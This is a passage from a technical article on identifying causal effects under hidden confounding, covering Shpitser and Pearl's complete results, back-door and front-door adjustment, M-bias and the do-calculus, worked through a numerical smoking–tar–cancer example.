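# Identifying causal effects under hidden confounding: the complete results of Shpitser and Pearl and what they imply for correcting bias

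## What hidden confounding does to data, and what it means for an effect to be identifiable

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, such as what a drug does to the patients who take it. It often has to rely on data collected without an experiment. In such data, two quantities can rise and fall together because one influences the other or because a third factor influences both, and the two quantities alone may not show which is the case. The influence of a third factor on both is called confounding. If the data include that factor, an analyst can usually adjust for it. An unrecorded variable that influences two or more recorded ones is called a hidden confounder. When one is present, a comparison of treated with untreated cases may overstate the effect of the treatment or even get its sign wrong.

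*Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) illustrates hidden confounding with smoking. Smoking and lung cancer may be correlated because smoking causes cancer, or because people with a genetic disposition to smoke also carry a gene that raises their risk of cancer. In the second case, quitting would not lower their risk. Both explanations can fit the same statistics. A randomised experiment would distinguish between them, because a coin toss would decide who smokes, regardless of their genes. But such an experiment would be unethical, and in many other fields experiments are too expensive.

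The alternative is to combine observational records with assumptions about what influences what, and to ask whether together they determine the size of the effect. In 2006, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl at the University of California, Los Angeles, and, in separate work, Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta at the University of South Carolina answered this question for any assumptions that can be drawn as a causal graph. Their procedures either return a formula for the effect in terms of the recorded data or show that no such formula exists.

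### Structural causal models and interventions

The formal treatment starts from a structural causal model, which Shpitser and Pearl call a probabilistic causal model. It has four parts: a set U of unobserved background variables, a set V of recorded variables, a function for each recorded variable that computes its value from some of the other variables, and a probability distribution P(u) over the background variables. The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the background variables. P(u) and the functions determine the observational distribution P(v), which is the joint distribution of the recorded variables when nobody intervenes.

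The running example is a small model with invented numbers. It has the same structure as a case in Pearl's (1995) *Causal diagrams for empirical research*. X is smoking, M is tar in a person's lungs and Y is lung cancer. U is an unrecorded genotype that promotes cancer and makes its carriers crave nicotine. Each variable is either 0 or 1.

- U is a fair coin, so P(U=1) = 0.5.
- P(X=1 | U) is 0.8 for U=1 and 0.2 for U=0.
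- P(M=1 | X) is 0.9 for X=1 and 0.1 for X=0.
- P(Y=1 | M, U) = 0.1 + 0.3M + 0.5U.

To turn these probabilities into functions, give each recorded variable a private random number, e_X, e_M or e_Y, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1:

- X = 1 if e_X < 0.2 + 0.6U, and otherwise 0
- M = 1 if e_M < 0.1 + 0.8X, and otherwise 0
- Y = 1 if e_Y < 0.1 + 0.3M + 0.5U, and otherwise 0

U is a hidden confounder because it enters the functions for both X and Y. The private numbers are also unrecorded, but each enters only one function and so creates no link between variables.

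An intervention, written do(x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Pearl credits this idea of "wiping out" equations to Strotz and Wold (1960). For instance, a total ban on smoking replaces the first of the three lines above with X = 0, while tar still responds to smoking, and cancer to tar and genotype, as before. The assumption that the other mechanisms stay the same is called modularity. A ban that drove people to contraband cigarettes with more tar would violate it, because the second function would also change. The analyst has to judge whether a real policy is a clean intervention of this kind, because the theory does not determine this, as Tian and Shpitser (2009) say explicitly in *On Identifying Causal Effects*.

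The distribution of Y in the altered model is the interventional distribution P(y | do(x)), also called the causal effect of x on Y. It is distinct from P(y | x), the distribution of Y among the cases in which X happened to equal x. Standard probability notation has no symbol for this distinction, and *A Causal Calculus for Statistical Research* (1995) blames this for many statisticians' reluctance to take up causal problems.

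### Why seeing differs from doing

In the running example the joint distribution of all four variables is a product with one factor for each of them:

P(u, x, m, y) = P(u) P(x | u) P(m | x) P(y | m, u)

Intervening on X removes the factor P(x | u), because the genotype no longer has any say in who smokes. What remains, with X held at x, is the truncated factorisation. Summing it over U and M gives the causal effect, which can stand beside the ordinary conditional distribution:

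P(y | do(x)) = Σ_u Σ_m P(u) P(m | x) P(y | m, u)

P(y | x) = Σ_u Σ_m P(u | x) P(m | x) P(y | m, u)

The two expressions differ only in the distribution they use to average over the genotype. The causal effect uses P(u), the distribution in the whole population, while the conditional distribution uses P(u | x), the distribution among people who chose x. In this model, the probability of carrying the genotype is 0.8 for smokers, 0.2 for non-smokers, and 0.5 for the whole population.

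Among observed smokers, the probability of cancer is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.77. If everyone had to smoke, the probability would be 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.62.

| | X=1 | X=0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(U=1 \| X) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| P(Y=1 \| X), observed | 0.77 | 0.23 | **0.54** |
| P(Y=1 \| do(X)), under intervention | 0.62 | 0.38 | **0.24** |

The observed difference of 0.54 is more than twice the true effect of 0.24. Of this difference, 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 runs through tar, and the other 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 arises only because carriers of the genotype smoke more. But confounding does not always inflate an effect. If the genotype instead protected against cancer, with P(Y=1 | M, U) = 0.6 + 0.3M − 0.5U, the true effect of smoking would still be 0.24, but the observed difference would be 0.24 − 0.30 = −0.06, and smoking would look mildly beneficial.

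### Causal graphs

In real problems, researchers don't know the functions, but they may be willing to defend a list of which variables can influence which. A causal graph represents only that list. It has an arrow from one recorded variable to another if the first may be an input to the second's function. A bidirected edge, X ↔ Y, marks a possible hidden confounder of X and Y. The graph of the running example is X → M → Y together with X ↔ Y.

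An arrow in such a graph is a weak assumption, since it only allows for an influence, which may be zero. The missing edges represent the strong claims, which Pearl calls "negative causal assertions". The missing arrow from X to Y represents the assumption that smoking causes cancer only through tar. The lack of a bidirected edge at M represents the assumption that nothing unrecorded affects both tar and smoking, or both tar and cancer. If either assumption is false, a calculation that relies on it can be wrong, and Pearl concedes that such assumptions usually cannot be tested with observational data.

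Two conventions simplify the mathematics. The graph has no cycles, so no variable is indirectly a cause of itself, and each background variable enters at most two functions, so an edge with two ends is enough to represent it. The second convention is only a mild restriction, because a hidden cause of three recorded variables can be drawn as a bidirected edge between each pair of them. Huang and Valtorta (2006), in *Identifiability in Causal Bayesian Networks*, use a conversion of this sort, which turns a graph with any pattern of hidden variables into one with bidirected edges without changing which effects are identifiable.

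### What identifiability means

An analyst of the running example would hold the graph and the distribution of X, M and Y, but not U. With unlimited data that distribution would look like this:

| X | M | Share of population | P(Y=1 \| X, M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.2 |

Is this enough to recover 0.24? Shpitser and Pearl give a general definition that makes the question exact. Take a set of assumptions, some available information and a quantity of interest. The quantity is identifiable if the information determines it uniquely in every model that satisfies the assumptions, so that any two models which agree on the information also agree on the quantity. Here the assumptions are the graph G, the information is P(v) and the quantity is P(y | do(x)). The causal effect is therefore identifiable when, for every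 pair of models M₁ and M₂ with graph G,

if P(v) is the same in M₁ and M₂, then P(y | do(x)) is the same in M₁ and M₂.

Under this definition, proving that an effect is identifiable requires an argument that covers infinitely many models, which in practice means deriving a formula. Proving that it is not identifiable requires only two models with the same graph and observational distribution in which the effect differs.

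The running example yields such models once M is no longer recorded. The analyst then has only P(x, y) and the graph X → Y with X ↔ Y. Half the population smokes, and the cancer rates in the two groups are 0.77 and 0.23. At least three different models produce exactly these figures.

| Model | Where X comes from | P(Y=1 \| its causes) | Observed difference | Effect of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Depends on U, as before | 0.13 + 0.24X + 0.5U | 0.54 | 0.24 |
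| B | Copies a hidden fair coin W | 0.23 + 0.54W | 0.54 | 0 |
| C | A fair coin of its own | 0.23 + 0.54X | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Model A is the original with tar averaged out. In model B smoking is harmless and the hidden variable accounts for the whole association, and in model C there is no confounding. The graph allows all three because its edges represent possible influences, not certain ones. Any method that uses only P(x, y) and the graph gets the same input from each model, so it must give the same answer, which can be right for at most one of them. Shpitser and Pearl call this two-variable graph the bow arc graph and prove that the effect is not identifiable in it. Recording M again removes the ambiguity. Every model that has the graph X → M → Y with X ↔ Y and reproduces the four rows of the earlier table gives an effect of 0.24, which the front-door formula recovers without using U.

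Whether an effect is identifiable therefore depends on the graph, on which variables are recorded and on which effect one asks about, not on the particular numbers in a dataset. Pearl gives the example of trials in which patients do not always take their randomly assigned treatment. One can calculate upper and lower bounds on the effect, and for some distributions the two bounds are equal. The effect is still not identifiable, because identifiability requires a unique answer for every positive distribution compatible with the graph.

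The word "positive" refers to a further condition, positivity, which requires the combinations of values a formula conditions on to have probability above zero. In the simplest case, the action under study must have some chance of occurring under every combination of confounders found in the population (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022, *Positivity*). The usual formal definitions of identifiability impose a stricter version and consider only models in which every combination of recorded values is possible, P(v) > 0. *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024) calls this standard notion "classical identifiability". The theorems rely on this condition. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) gives a graph for which, without positivity, methods based on Pearl's rules declare an effect identifiable when it is not. The running example satisfies the strict version, though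 its rarest combinations, such as a smoker with no tar and no cancer, each make up only 2.5 per cent of the population.

### Three errors that share the name bias

In everyday usage "bias" covers several ways for an estimate to be wrong, and they call for different remedies.

Sampling error comes from having finitely many records. With 1,000 people, half of them smokers, the observed difference in cancer rates has a standard error of about 0.027. With a million people, it is below 0.001. As the data grow, the observed difference converges to 0.54 rather than to the causal effect.

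A poorly fitted model fails to capture the observational distribution even where the data would allow it. Suppose an analyst fits a regression with a heavy penalty on large coefficients, which pulls the two estimated cancer rates towards the average, to 0.70 and 0.30. The estimated difference is then 0.40. A lighter penalty or a more flexible model will bring the rates back to 0.77 and 0.23, a difference of 0.54. Here the better fit improves the prediction of cancer but moves the estimate further from smoking's true effect of 0.24, because the regression estimates only P(y | x).

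The effect is not identifiable for an analyst who has no record of M. Models A, B and C assign the same probability to every possible dataset of X and Y, so no amount of such data can distinguish them, and neither can a larger neural network or a longer training run. Pearl makes the same point about farmers who decide for themselves which plots to fumigate, partly in response to last year's unmeasured eelworm population. The resulting bias interferes with the assessment of the treatment "regardless of sample size". Other kinds of information can help, such as a measurement of tar, an experiment or a further assumption that excludes some of the models.

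Hidden confounding does not by itself make an effect non-identifiable. The same unrecorded genotype is at work whether or not the analyst has measured tar. An analyst who has M can use a correct formula, so reporting 0.54 is an avoidable error, whereas no correct formula exists without M. Whether the effect is recoverable depends on the graph and must be determined before any estimation. Pearl describes identification analysis as reasoning about a sample so large that sampling variability no longer matters, with confidence intervals and the choice of a statistical model to follow afterwards.

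### From the do-calculus to the complete results

Pearl's 1995 paper introduced the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions, each with a condition to check on the graph. If some sequence of rewrites removes every do from an expression, the effect is identifiable, but whether the rules could reach every identifiable effect remained, in Pearl's words, "an open question". Tian and Pearl (2002), in *A General Identification Condition for Causal Effects*, divided the recorded variables into c-components, maximal sets whose members are connected by chains of bidirected edges ({X, Y} and {M} in the running example), and showed that P(v) splits into one computable factor for each. From this they derived an exact test for the effect of a single variable on all the others together: it is identifiable if and only if no chain of bidirected edges joins the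 variable to any of its children. For the effect on a chosen subset of variables, the test could confirm identifiability but not refute it. Tian and Pearl then developed a more general algorithm, but nobody knew whether an effect on which it failed might still be identifiable. Huang and Valtorta proved in a report dated March 2006 that no such effect is. Shpitser and Pearl (2006), in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, independently reached the same conclusion, with an algorithm that became known as ID and a graphical pattern, the hedge, that explains its failures. They also proved that the do-calculus is complete, as did Huang and Valtorta in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, a paper of the same year whose online copy dates from 2012. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, describes ID as sound,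 because it returns a correct formula whenever the graph identifies the effect, and complete, because it reports failure whenever the graph does not. Lodato, Hiranandani and Iyer (2026), in *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm*, treat its correctness as well established, show that it runs in time polynomial in the number of variables, and study the form of its formulas, which has received much less attention.

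## Drawing the graph and trying the simple corrections

Because identifiability depends on the graph, an analysis starts by drawing one. People who know a subject usually begin with more detail than they need: they name the hidden variables one by one and draw arrows among them. A procedure called latent projection reduces such a drawing to the recorded variables. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *On the Testable Implications of Causal Models with Hidden Variables*, credit it to Verma and give it in four steps:

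1. Draw a node for each recorded variable and leave out the hidden ones.
2. Copy every arrow that joins two recorded variables.
3. Draw an arrow from A to B if the detailed drawing has a directed path from A to B that passes only through hidden variables.
4. Draw A ↔ B if some hidden variable has directed paths to both A and B that pass only through hidden variables.

Suppose a detailed drawing of the running example has five hidden variables: the genotype U, nicotine craving C, the speed L at which a person's lungs clear tar, lung cell damage D, and the number of doctor visits S.

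| Detailed drawing | Projection |
|---|---|
| X → M | X → M |
| M → D → Y | M → Y |
| X ← C ← U → Y | X ↔ Y |
| L → M | no edge |
| X → S ← Y | no edge |

The result is the graph from the previous section, X → M → Y with X ↔ Y. L adds no edge because it affects only one recorded variable. S adds none because a common effect does not make its causes vary together. That changes if S determines who enters the dataset, for instance because the records come from a clinic. The resulting distortion is called selection bias.

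Like Huang and Valtorta's conversion, the projection does not change which effects are identifiable. According to *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020), detailed graphs with the same projection also share the formulas for those effects. An analyst therefore needs to decide only whether smoking and cancer may share a hidden cause, not whether the genotype affects smoking through craving or in some other way.

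### Which assumptions the data can test

Each edge missing from the projected graph is an assumption, and some of these assumptions have consequences that an analyst can check. The simplest are conditional independences, which a rule called d-separation reads off the graph. The rule concerns paths, which are sequences of edges that may run along the arrows or against them. A variable in the middle of a path is a collider if the edges on both sides have arrowheads at it, as C does in A → C ← B and in A ↔ C ← B. A set of variables Z blocks a path in either of two cases:

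- The path contains a variable that belongs to Z and is not a collider.
- The path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants belongs to Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them. Shpitser and Pearl state the theorem that X and Y are then independent given Z in every model with that graph. Colliders are treated differently from other variables on a path because looking only at cases with a given value of a common effect creates an association between its causes. For example, suppose a machine stops exactly when either of two fuses blows, and the fuses fail independently. Among stopped machines, if one fuse is intact, the other must have blown.

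In the running example, d-separation gives us nothing to test, because no set of recorded variables separates any two of X, M and Y. Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022), in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*, note that this graph places no restriction at all on the distribution of the three. Data on these variables alone therefore cannot contradict the claim that smoking causes cancer only through tar, or the claim that tar shares no hidden cause with smoking or cancer.

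Recording a fourth variable, the local cigarette tax W, can change this. Suppose the tax is low (W = 0) for some people and high (W = 1) for others, and the high tax halves the smoking rate, to 0.4 among carriers of the genotype and 0.1 among everyone else. If the tax affects nothing else directly and shares no hidden cause with the other variables, the graph is W → X → M → Y with X ↔ Y. This graph has the same shape as an example that Tian and Pearl take from Verma and Pearl (1990), and it has two testable consequences.

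One is an ordinary independence. X d-separates W from M, so tar should not vary with the tax among smokers or among non-smokers. If smokers in high-tax areas had more tar, perhaps because they smoked each cigarette down to the end, the graph would be wrong.

The other is an equality that no conditional independence expresses, called a Verma constraint. It requires the quantity

Σ_x P(x | w) P(y | w, x, m)

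to be the same for every value of w. For people with tar in their lungs (M = 1), the numbers are as follows.

| | Low tax | High tax |
|---|---|---|
| P(X=1 \| W), share who smoke | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| P(Y=1 \| W, X=1, M=1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| P(Y=1 \| W, X=0, M=1) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average, weighted by the share who smoke | **0.65** | **0.65** |

Among non-smokers with tar, cancer is more common where the tax is high, but only because the tax has led many carriers of the genotype not to smoke, so carriers make up 40 per cent of non-smokers instead of 20 per cent. The weighted average does not change, because summing over x removes the smoking decision and leaves Σ_u P(u) P(y | m, u), which does not include the tax.

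*Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs* (Richardson, Evans and colleagues, 2017) shows how to read such a constraint as an independence. Dividing the joint distribution by the conditional probability of M mimics setting M from outside, and W and Y are independent in the resulting distribution.

The analyst can use the constraint to check the assumption about tar. Suppose smoking also adds 0.1 to the risk of cancer by some route other than tar. The two averages then become 0.70 and 0.675. They differ because more people smoke where the tax is low. Bhattacharya and Nabi build a statistical test on this idea. In their example, smoking leads to heart disease through hypertension, and a prior history of hypertension takes the place of the tax. They prove that if the constraint holds, no chain of bidirected edges joins the treatment to any variable it directly affects, which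 is enough to make its effects identifiable.

Their proof also assumes that M lies between treatment and outcome, that the treatment does not influence the fourth variable, and that this variable is associated with the treatment, and with the outcome once treatment and M are held fixed. It further requires a form of faithfulness, which means that equalities in the data come from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. Without faithfulness, the test can refute the graph when the constraint is violated but cannot confirm it when the constraint holds. The test also needs a lot of data to detect a violation as small as the gap between 0.70 and 0.675.

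Tian and Pearl give a procedure for finding constraints of both types in any graph, but they could not say whether it finds all of them. Richardson and colleagues later developed a factorisation of the observational distribution that, Shpitser reports, captures every equality a hidden-variable graph implies. It leaves out the inequalities that some graphs also imply. Any assumption that affects neither the equalities nor the inequalities has to rest on knowledge of the subject.

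### When nobody can defend a single graph

If the analyst does not know enough to draw a graph, the data can sometimes narrow the choice. Causal discovery algorithms test for independences and look for the graphs that would produce them. They usually assume the Markov condition, which says that variables d-separated in the graph are independent in the data, and its converse, faithfulness. *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (2026) points out that faithfulness can fail even in simple linear models, when the contributions of several paths cancel exactly. For example, a drug that raises a risk by one route and lowers it equally by another would appear unrelated to that risk.

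Many graphs imply the same independences, so discovery normally ends with a class of graphs. The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm, which allows for hidden confounders, summarises the class in a partial ancestral graph (PAG). *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that the marks at the ends of a PAG's edges show which statements about causal ancestry hold throughout the class and which remain undetermined. If there is no selection bias, an arrowhead at B on an edge between A and B means that B is not a cause of A in any graph of the class, a tail at B means that it is a cause in all of them, and a circle leaves this undetermined.

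In *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence*, Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim (2019) gave the first complete identification algorithm that takes a PAG instead of a single graph. They call an effect identifiable from a PAG if it is identifiable by the same formula in every graph the PAG represents. Their algorithm returns such a formula whenever one exists and otherwise reports failure. Checking each graph separately is impractical for larger problems, because the number of graphs can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

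The 2019 algorithm assumes there is no selection bias. Chen and Mooij (2026), in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, removed this assumption and proved that their algorithm is also complete. Their algorithm uses data from the selected population and returns the effect in that population, so applying it to data on clinic patients would not give the effect in the general population. Their results also cover PAGs produced by certain algorithms that combine observational data with experiments and background knowledge.

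These algorithms are complete, so they find every identifiable effect, but there may be few. In *Do-calculus when the True Graph Is Unknown*, Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Järvisalo generated random graphs with five recorded variables and compared the effects identifiable from the true graph with those identifiable from its class. When X was a cause of Y, a significant number of effects were identifiable from the graph, but almost none were identifiable from the class alone. Adding the true causal order of the variables helped only a little, because an order does not rule out hidden confounders.

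The running example is one of the cases where the data alone don't yield a formula for the effect. X, M and Y show no independence of any kind, and as Richardson and colleagues note, FCI then returns a graph in which edges join all the variables and no edge has a direction. This graph doesn't even rule out that cancer causes smoking. An analyst can still compute bounds that hold for every graph in the class, as *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026) describes, but getting the figure of 0.24 requires assumptions that these data cannot supply.

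### Back-door adjustment

With a graph in hand, the first correction to try is the familiar one of comparing like with like. The back-door criterion specifies which variables make this work. A back-door path from X to Y is a path that begins with an arrowhead at X, such as X ← Z → Y or X ↔ Y. A set of recorded variables Z satisfies the criterion if

- no variable in Z is a descendant of X, and
- Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y.

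The causal effect is then identifiable, and the formula compares people with the same value of Z and averages over the whole population:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

If the genotype were recorded, the analyst in the running example could use it as Z. Cancer rates among smokers are 0.87 for carriers and 0.37 for others, and among non-smokers they are 0.63 and 0.13. Half the population carries the genotype, so the correct averages are 0.62 for smoking and 0.38 for not smoking.

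Without the genotype, no set of recorded variables blocks the path X ↔ Y. The only variable left to adjust for is tar, which is a descendant of smoking. An analyst who adjusts for it anyway compares smokers and non-smokers with the same amount of tar and finds a difference of 0.30 at both tar levels (0.8 against 0.5, and 0.5 against 0.2). None of this difference is causal, because holding tar fixed removes the whole causal effect of 0.24 and keeps all of the confounding.

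The criterion does succeed for a different question in the same graph. To find the effect of tar on cancer, one has to block the path M ← X ↔ Y, and X does so. Tian and Shpitser use this as their example of the formula, and with the numbers of the running example it gives

P(Y=1 | do(M=1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

P(Y=1 | do(M=0)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35

The difference, 0.30, is the true effect of tar.

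If no bidirected edge touches X, no search is needed, because Tian and Pearl show that adjusting for the direct causes of X is always enough. An analyst who has only a class of graphs can use the generalised back-door criterion of Maathuis and Colombo (2015), which covers PAGs.

### How one more variable can create bias

Adjusting for everything recorded before the treatment can create bias, as the M-shaped graph shows. Suppose X is taking a vitamin supplement and Y is heart disease. Worry about health, which is hidden, leads people both to take supplements and to have medical check-ups. A family history of heart disease, also hidden, leads people to have check-ups and raises their risk of heart disease. Assume that worry and family history are unrelated, and let Z be whether a person has had a check-up. The back-door path X ← worry → Z ← history → Y looks like the letter M when the hidden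 variables are drawn on top. Its projection is X ↔ Z ↔ Y.

Z is a collider on this path, so the path causes no bias if the analyst ignores Z, and simply comparing people who take the supplement with people who do not gives the correct answer. Adjusting for Z opens the path. Among people who have had a check-up, those who do not worry about their health are more likely to have a family history, since they must have had some other reason to see the doctor. Supplement users in this group will therefore have less inherited risk, and the supplement will appear to protect them even if it has no effect.

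In *A Bayesian Solution to the M-Bias Problem*, Rohde (2019) gives a table of 627 invented cases for a graph of this shape.

| | Outcome rate, treated | Outcome rate, untreated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 287 of 447 (0.64) | 52 of 180 (0.29) | **0.35** |
| Z = 0 | 47 of 147 (0.32) | 2 of 35 (0.06) | 0.26 |
| Z = 1 | 240 of 300 (0.80) | 50 of 145 (0.34) | 0.46 |

If the M-shaped graph is right, the estimate of the causal effect is 0.35. Putting the two lower rows into the back-door formula gives about 0.40 instead.

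This structure was the subject of a dispute in 2009. The statistician Donald Rubin took the standard Bayesian position that an analysis should condition on all the available variables, and that dropping one is ad hoc. Pearl and others replied that in an M-shaped graph, conditioning on the extra variable introduces bias. Rohde argues that the two positions are compatible. His Bayesian model conditions on every variable, including Z, but represents the situations before and after the intervention separately, and it recovers the same average effect as Pearl's analysis. No method that uses only this graph and these data, including his, can recover the effect among people with a particular value of Z. The figures of 0.26 and 0.46 are therefore valid for predicting a missing outcome in the original data, but they are not effects for two kinds of people.

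Z may be both a collider and an ordinary confounder. If check-ups also led people to take supplements and directly changed their risk of heart disease, ignoring Z would leave the path X ← Z → Y open, and adjusting for Z would open X ↔ Z ↔ Y, so no choice of adjustment would be correct. Testing whether Z is associated with treatment and outcome cannot show whether it is a collider, a confounder or both, because the association is present in every case.

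### Front-door adjustment

When no set of variables blocks the back-door paths, a variable on the causal route may help. A set Z satisfies the front-door criterion for the effect of X on Y if

- Z intercepts every directed path from X to Y,
- no back-door path from X to Z is open, and
- X blocks every back-door path from Z to Y.

The effect is then identifiable and equals

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′)

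The symbol x′ runs over all values of X, regardless of the value x that the intervention sets.

In the running example, tar satisfies all three conditions, and the formula joins two simpler results. The first is the effect of smoking on tar. The only back-door path from X to M is X ↔ Y ← M, and the collider Y blocks it. The observed frequencies P(m | x) are therefore already causal: smoking raises the probability of tar from 0.1 to 0.9. The second is the effect of tar on cancer, which the back-door formula has given as 0.65 with tar and 0.35 without. Because smoking affects cancer only through tar, the analyst can chain the two steps:

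P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.35 = **0.62**

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.35 = **0.38**

The difference is 0.24, which is the true effect. The calculation uses only numbers from the table of X, M and Y, so it requires no guess at anyone's genotype and no assumption about how common the genotype is.

The drawback is that the front-door formula relies on certain edges being absent from the graph. If smoking adds 0.1 to the risk of cancer by a route other than tar, as in the earlier case, the true effect is 0.34. The average cancer rates with and without tar become 0.70 and 0.40, and the formula returns 0.67 − 0.43 = 0.24. It misses the entire direct effect, and the distribution of X, M and Y doesn't reveal the error, although the comparison of tax areas would.

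Bhattacharya and Nabi list several authors who doubt that the front-door assumptions are plausible in practice. A common worry is that whatever confounds treatment and outcome will probably affect the intermediate variable as well. They also cite empirical evaluations in which front-door estimates were reasonable in settings where one would expect hidden confounding. Neither the doubts nor the evaluations settle whether the assumptions hold in a new case, so the analyst has to argue for the missing edges or find a fourth variable to test them.

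The front-door formula can be useful even when back-door adjustment is possible. Hyttinen and colleagues simulated binary data from a graph in which X affects Y through Z, a recorded variable H influences Y and shares a hidden cause with X, and another recorded variable also shares a hidden cause with X. This is one of the rare graphs whose equivalence class alone is enough to identify the effect, either by back-door adjustment for H or by front-door adjustment through Z. In samples of 1,000 to 5,000, the front-door estimate seemed to be more accurate than the back-door estimate, although sampling directly from the model under intervention did better than either.

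### A single test that covers both

Checking candidate sets one at a time is tedious, and some effects are identifiable although neither criterion applies. Tian and Pearl's 2002 test handles a single treatment X and any outcome Y. It takes three steps:

1. Delete every variable that is neither Y nor an ancestor of Y.
2. In what remains, find all the variables that chains of bidirected edges connect to X.
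3. See whether any child of X is among them.

If none is, the effect is identifiable. In the running example, every variable is Y or an ancestor of Y. The only bidirected edge joins X to Y, and the only child of X is M, so the effect passes the test. Tian and Pearl prove that whenever the back-door or front-door criterion succeeds for a single treatment and a single outcome, so does this test. They conclude that what matters in practice is whether confounding links the treatment to the variables it directly affects on the way to the outcome, rather than to the outcome itself.

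The deletion in the first step can change the result. In the M-shaped graph, the chain X ↔ Z ↔ Y connects X to its child Y, so Tian and Pearl's exact criterion for the effect of X on all other variables together shows that the joint effect on Z and Y is not identifiable. But Z is not an ancestor of Y, so the first step deletes it. No bidirected edge then remains, and the effect on Y alone is identifiable.

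A formula comes with the test. Arrange the remaining variables so that causes precede effects, and write P(v) as a product of the probability of each variable given all the earlier ones. Let Q be the product of the factors that belong to the c-component of X. Then the effect of X on all the other remaining variables is

(P(v) / Q) × Σ_x Q

and summing out everything except Y gives P(y | do(x)). For the running example Q = P(x) P(y | x, m), and P(v) / Q = P(m | x). Substituting these and summing over m reproduces the front-door formula.

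One of Tian and Pearl's own examples goes beyond both criteria. Its arrows are X → A → B → Y, X → Y and A → Y, and its bidirected edges are X ↔ B and A ↔ Y. The front-door criterion fails because the direct arrow X → Y bypasses every intermediate variable. The back-door criterion fails because only B could block the path X ↔ B → Y, and B is a descendant of X. But the children of X are A and Y, and the only variable that shares its c-component is B. The effect is identifiable and equals

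P(y | do(x)) = Σ_a Σ_b P(a | x) P(y | x, a, b) Σ_x′ P(b | x′, a) P(x′)

Few analysts would arrive at this by intuition.

If any of these checks passes, the effect is identifiable, given the graph, but a failed check does not prove that it isn't. Consider the graph R → T → X → Y with R ↔ X and R ↔ Y. Tian and Pearl's test fails because every variable other than Y is an ancestor of Y, and the chain X ↔ R ↔ Y connects X to its child Y. Back-door adjustment also fails, because adjusting for R or T opens the path X ↔ R ↔ Y, as in the M-shaped graph, and adjusting for neither leaves X ← T ← R ↔ Y open.

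There is a way round through T. Adjusting for R gives the joint distribution of X and Y when someone sets T from outside. Setting T also cuts the arrow from R to T, which leaves R as an unopened collider between X and Y, so that no confounding between them remains. The effect is then an ordinary conditional probability within that distribution:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_r P(x, y | r, t) P(r) / Σ_r P(x | r, t) P(r)

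Any value of t gives the same answer. The bow arc graph from the previous section fails the same checks, but no formula exists for it. Telling the two cases apart requires a complete procedure such as the ID algorithm.

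## Running the ID algorithm

The ID algorithm settles such cases with a fixed list of checks. It builds on the do-calculus, whose rules justify each step, and on the factorisation of P(v) over c-components, which breaks the problem into smaller ones.

### The three rules of do-calculus

Each rule allows one change to an expression if a d-separation holds in a reduced copy of the graph. X, Y, Z and W are any four disjoint sets of variables. "Edges into X" means all arrows and bidirected edges with an arrowhead at X.

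1. Rule 1 drops or adds an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the edges into X.
2. Rule 2 exchanges an action and an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the edges into X and the arrows out of Z.
3. Rule 3 drops or adds an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z in the graph without the edges into X and the edges into Z. Members of Z that are still ancestors of W after the first deletion keep their incoming edges.

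The smoking example has a simple case of each rule. Once an intervention sets smoking, the local tax gives no further information about cancer (rule 1). Tar has the same distribution whether smoking is set or observed, so P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x) (rule 2). Putting tar into people's lungs does not change whether they smoke, so P(x | do(m)) = P(x) (rule 3).

Together with ordinary probability theory, the rules yield the front-door formula:

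| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| P(y \| do(x)) = Σ_m P(y \| do(x), m) P(m \| do(x)) | probability theory |
| P(m \| do(x)) = P(m \| x) | rule 2 |
| P(y \| do(x), m) = P(y \| do(x), do(m)) | rule 2 |
| P(y \| do(x), do(m)) = P(y \| do(m)) | rule 3 |
| P(y \| do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y \| do(m), x′) P(x′ \| do(m)) | probability theory |
| = Σ_x′ P(y \| m, x′) P(x′) | rules 2 and 3 |

The third step turns an observation into an action, although the aim is to remove actions, so a user has to guess that this step will help. Tikka and Karvanen (2017) point out in *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* that the rules come with no order of use and do not directly indicate whether an effect is identifiable. The rules also work in both directions, and a user can always introduce another variable by summing over it, so the expressions to try never run out. A user who still has a do in the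 formula after a hundred rewrites cannot tell whether further rewrites could remove it.

### What the c-component factors mean

The factors of P(v) that the previous section used are themselves interventional distributions. If S₁, …, S_k are the c-components of the graph, then

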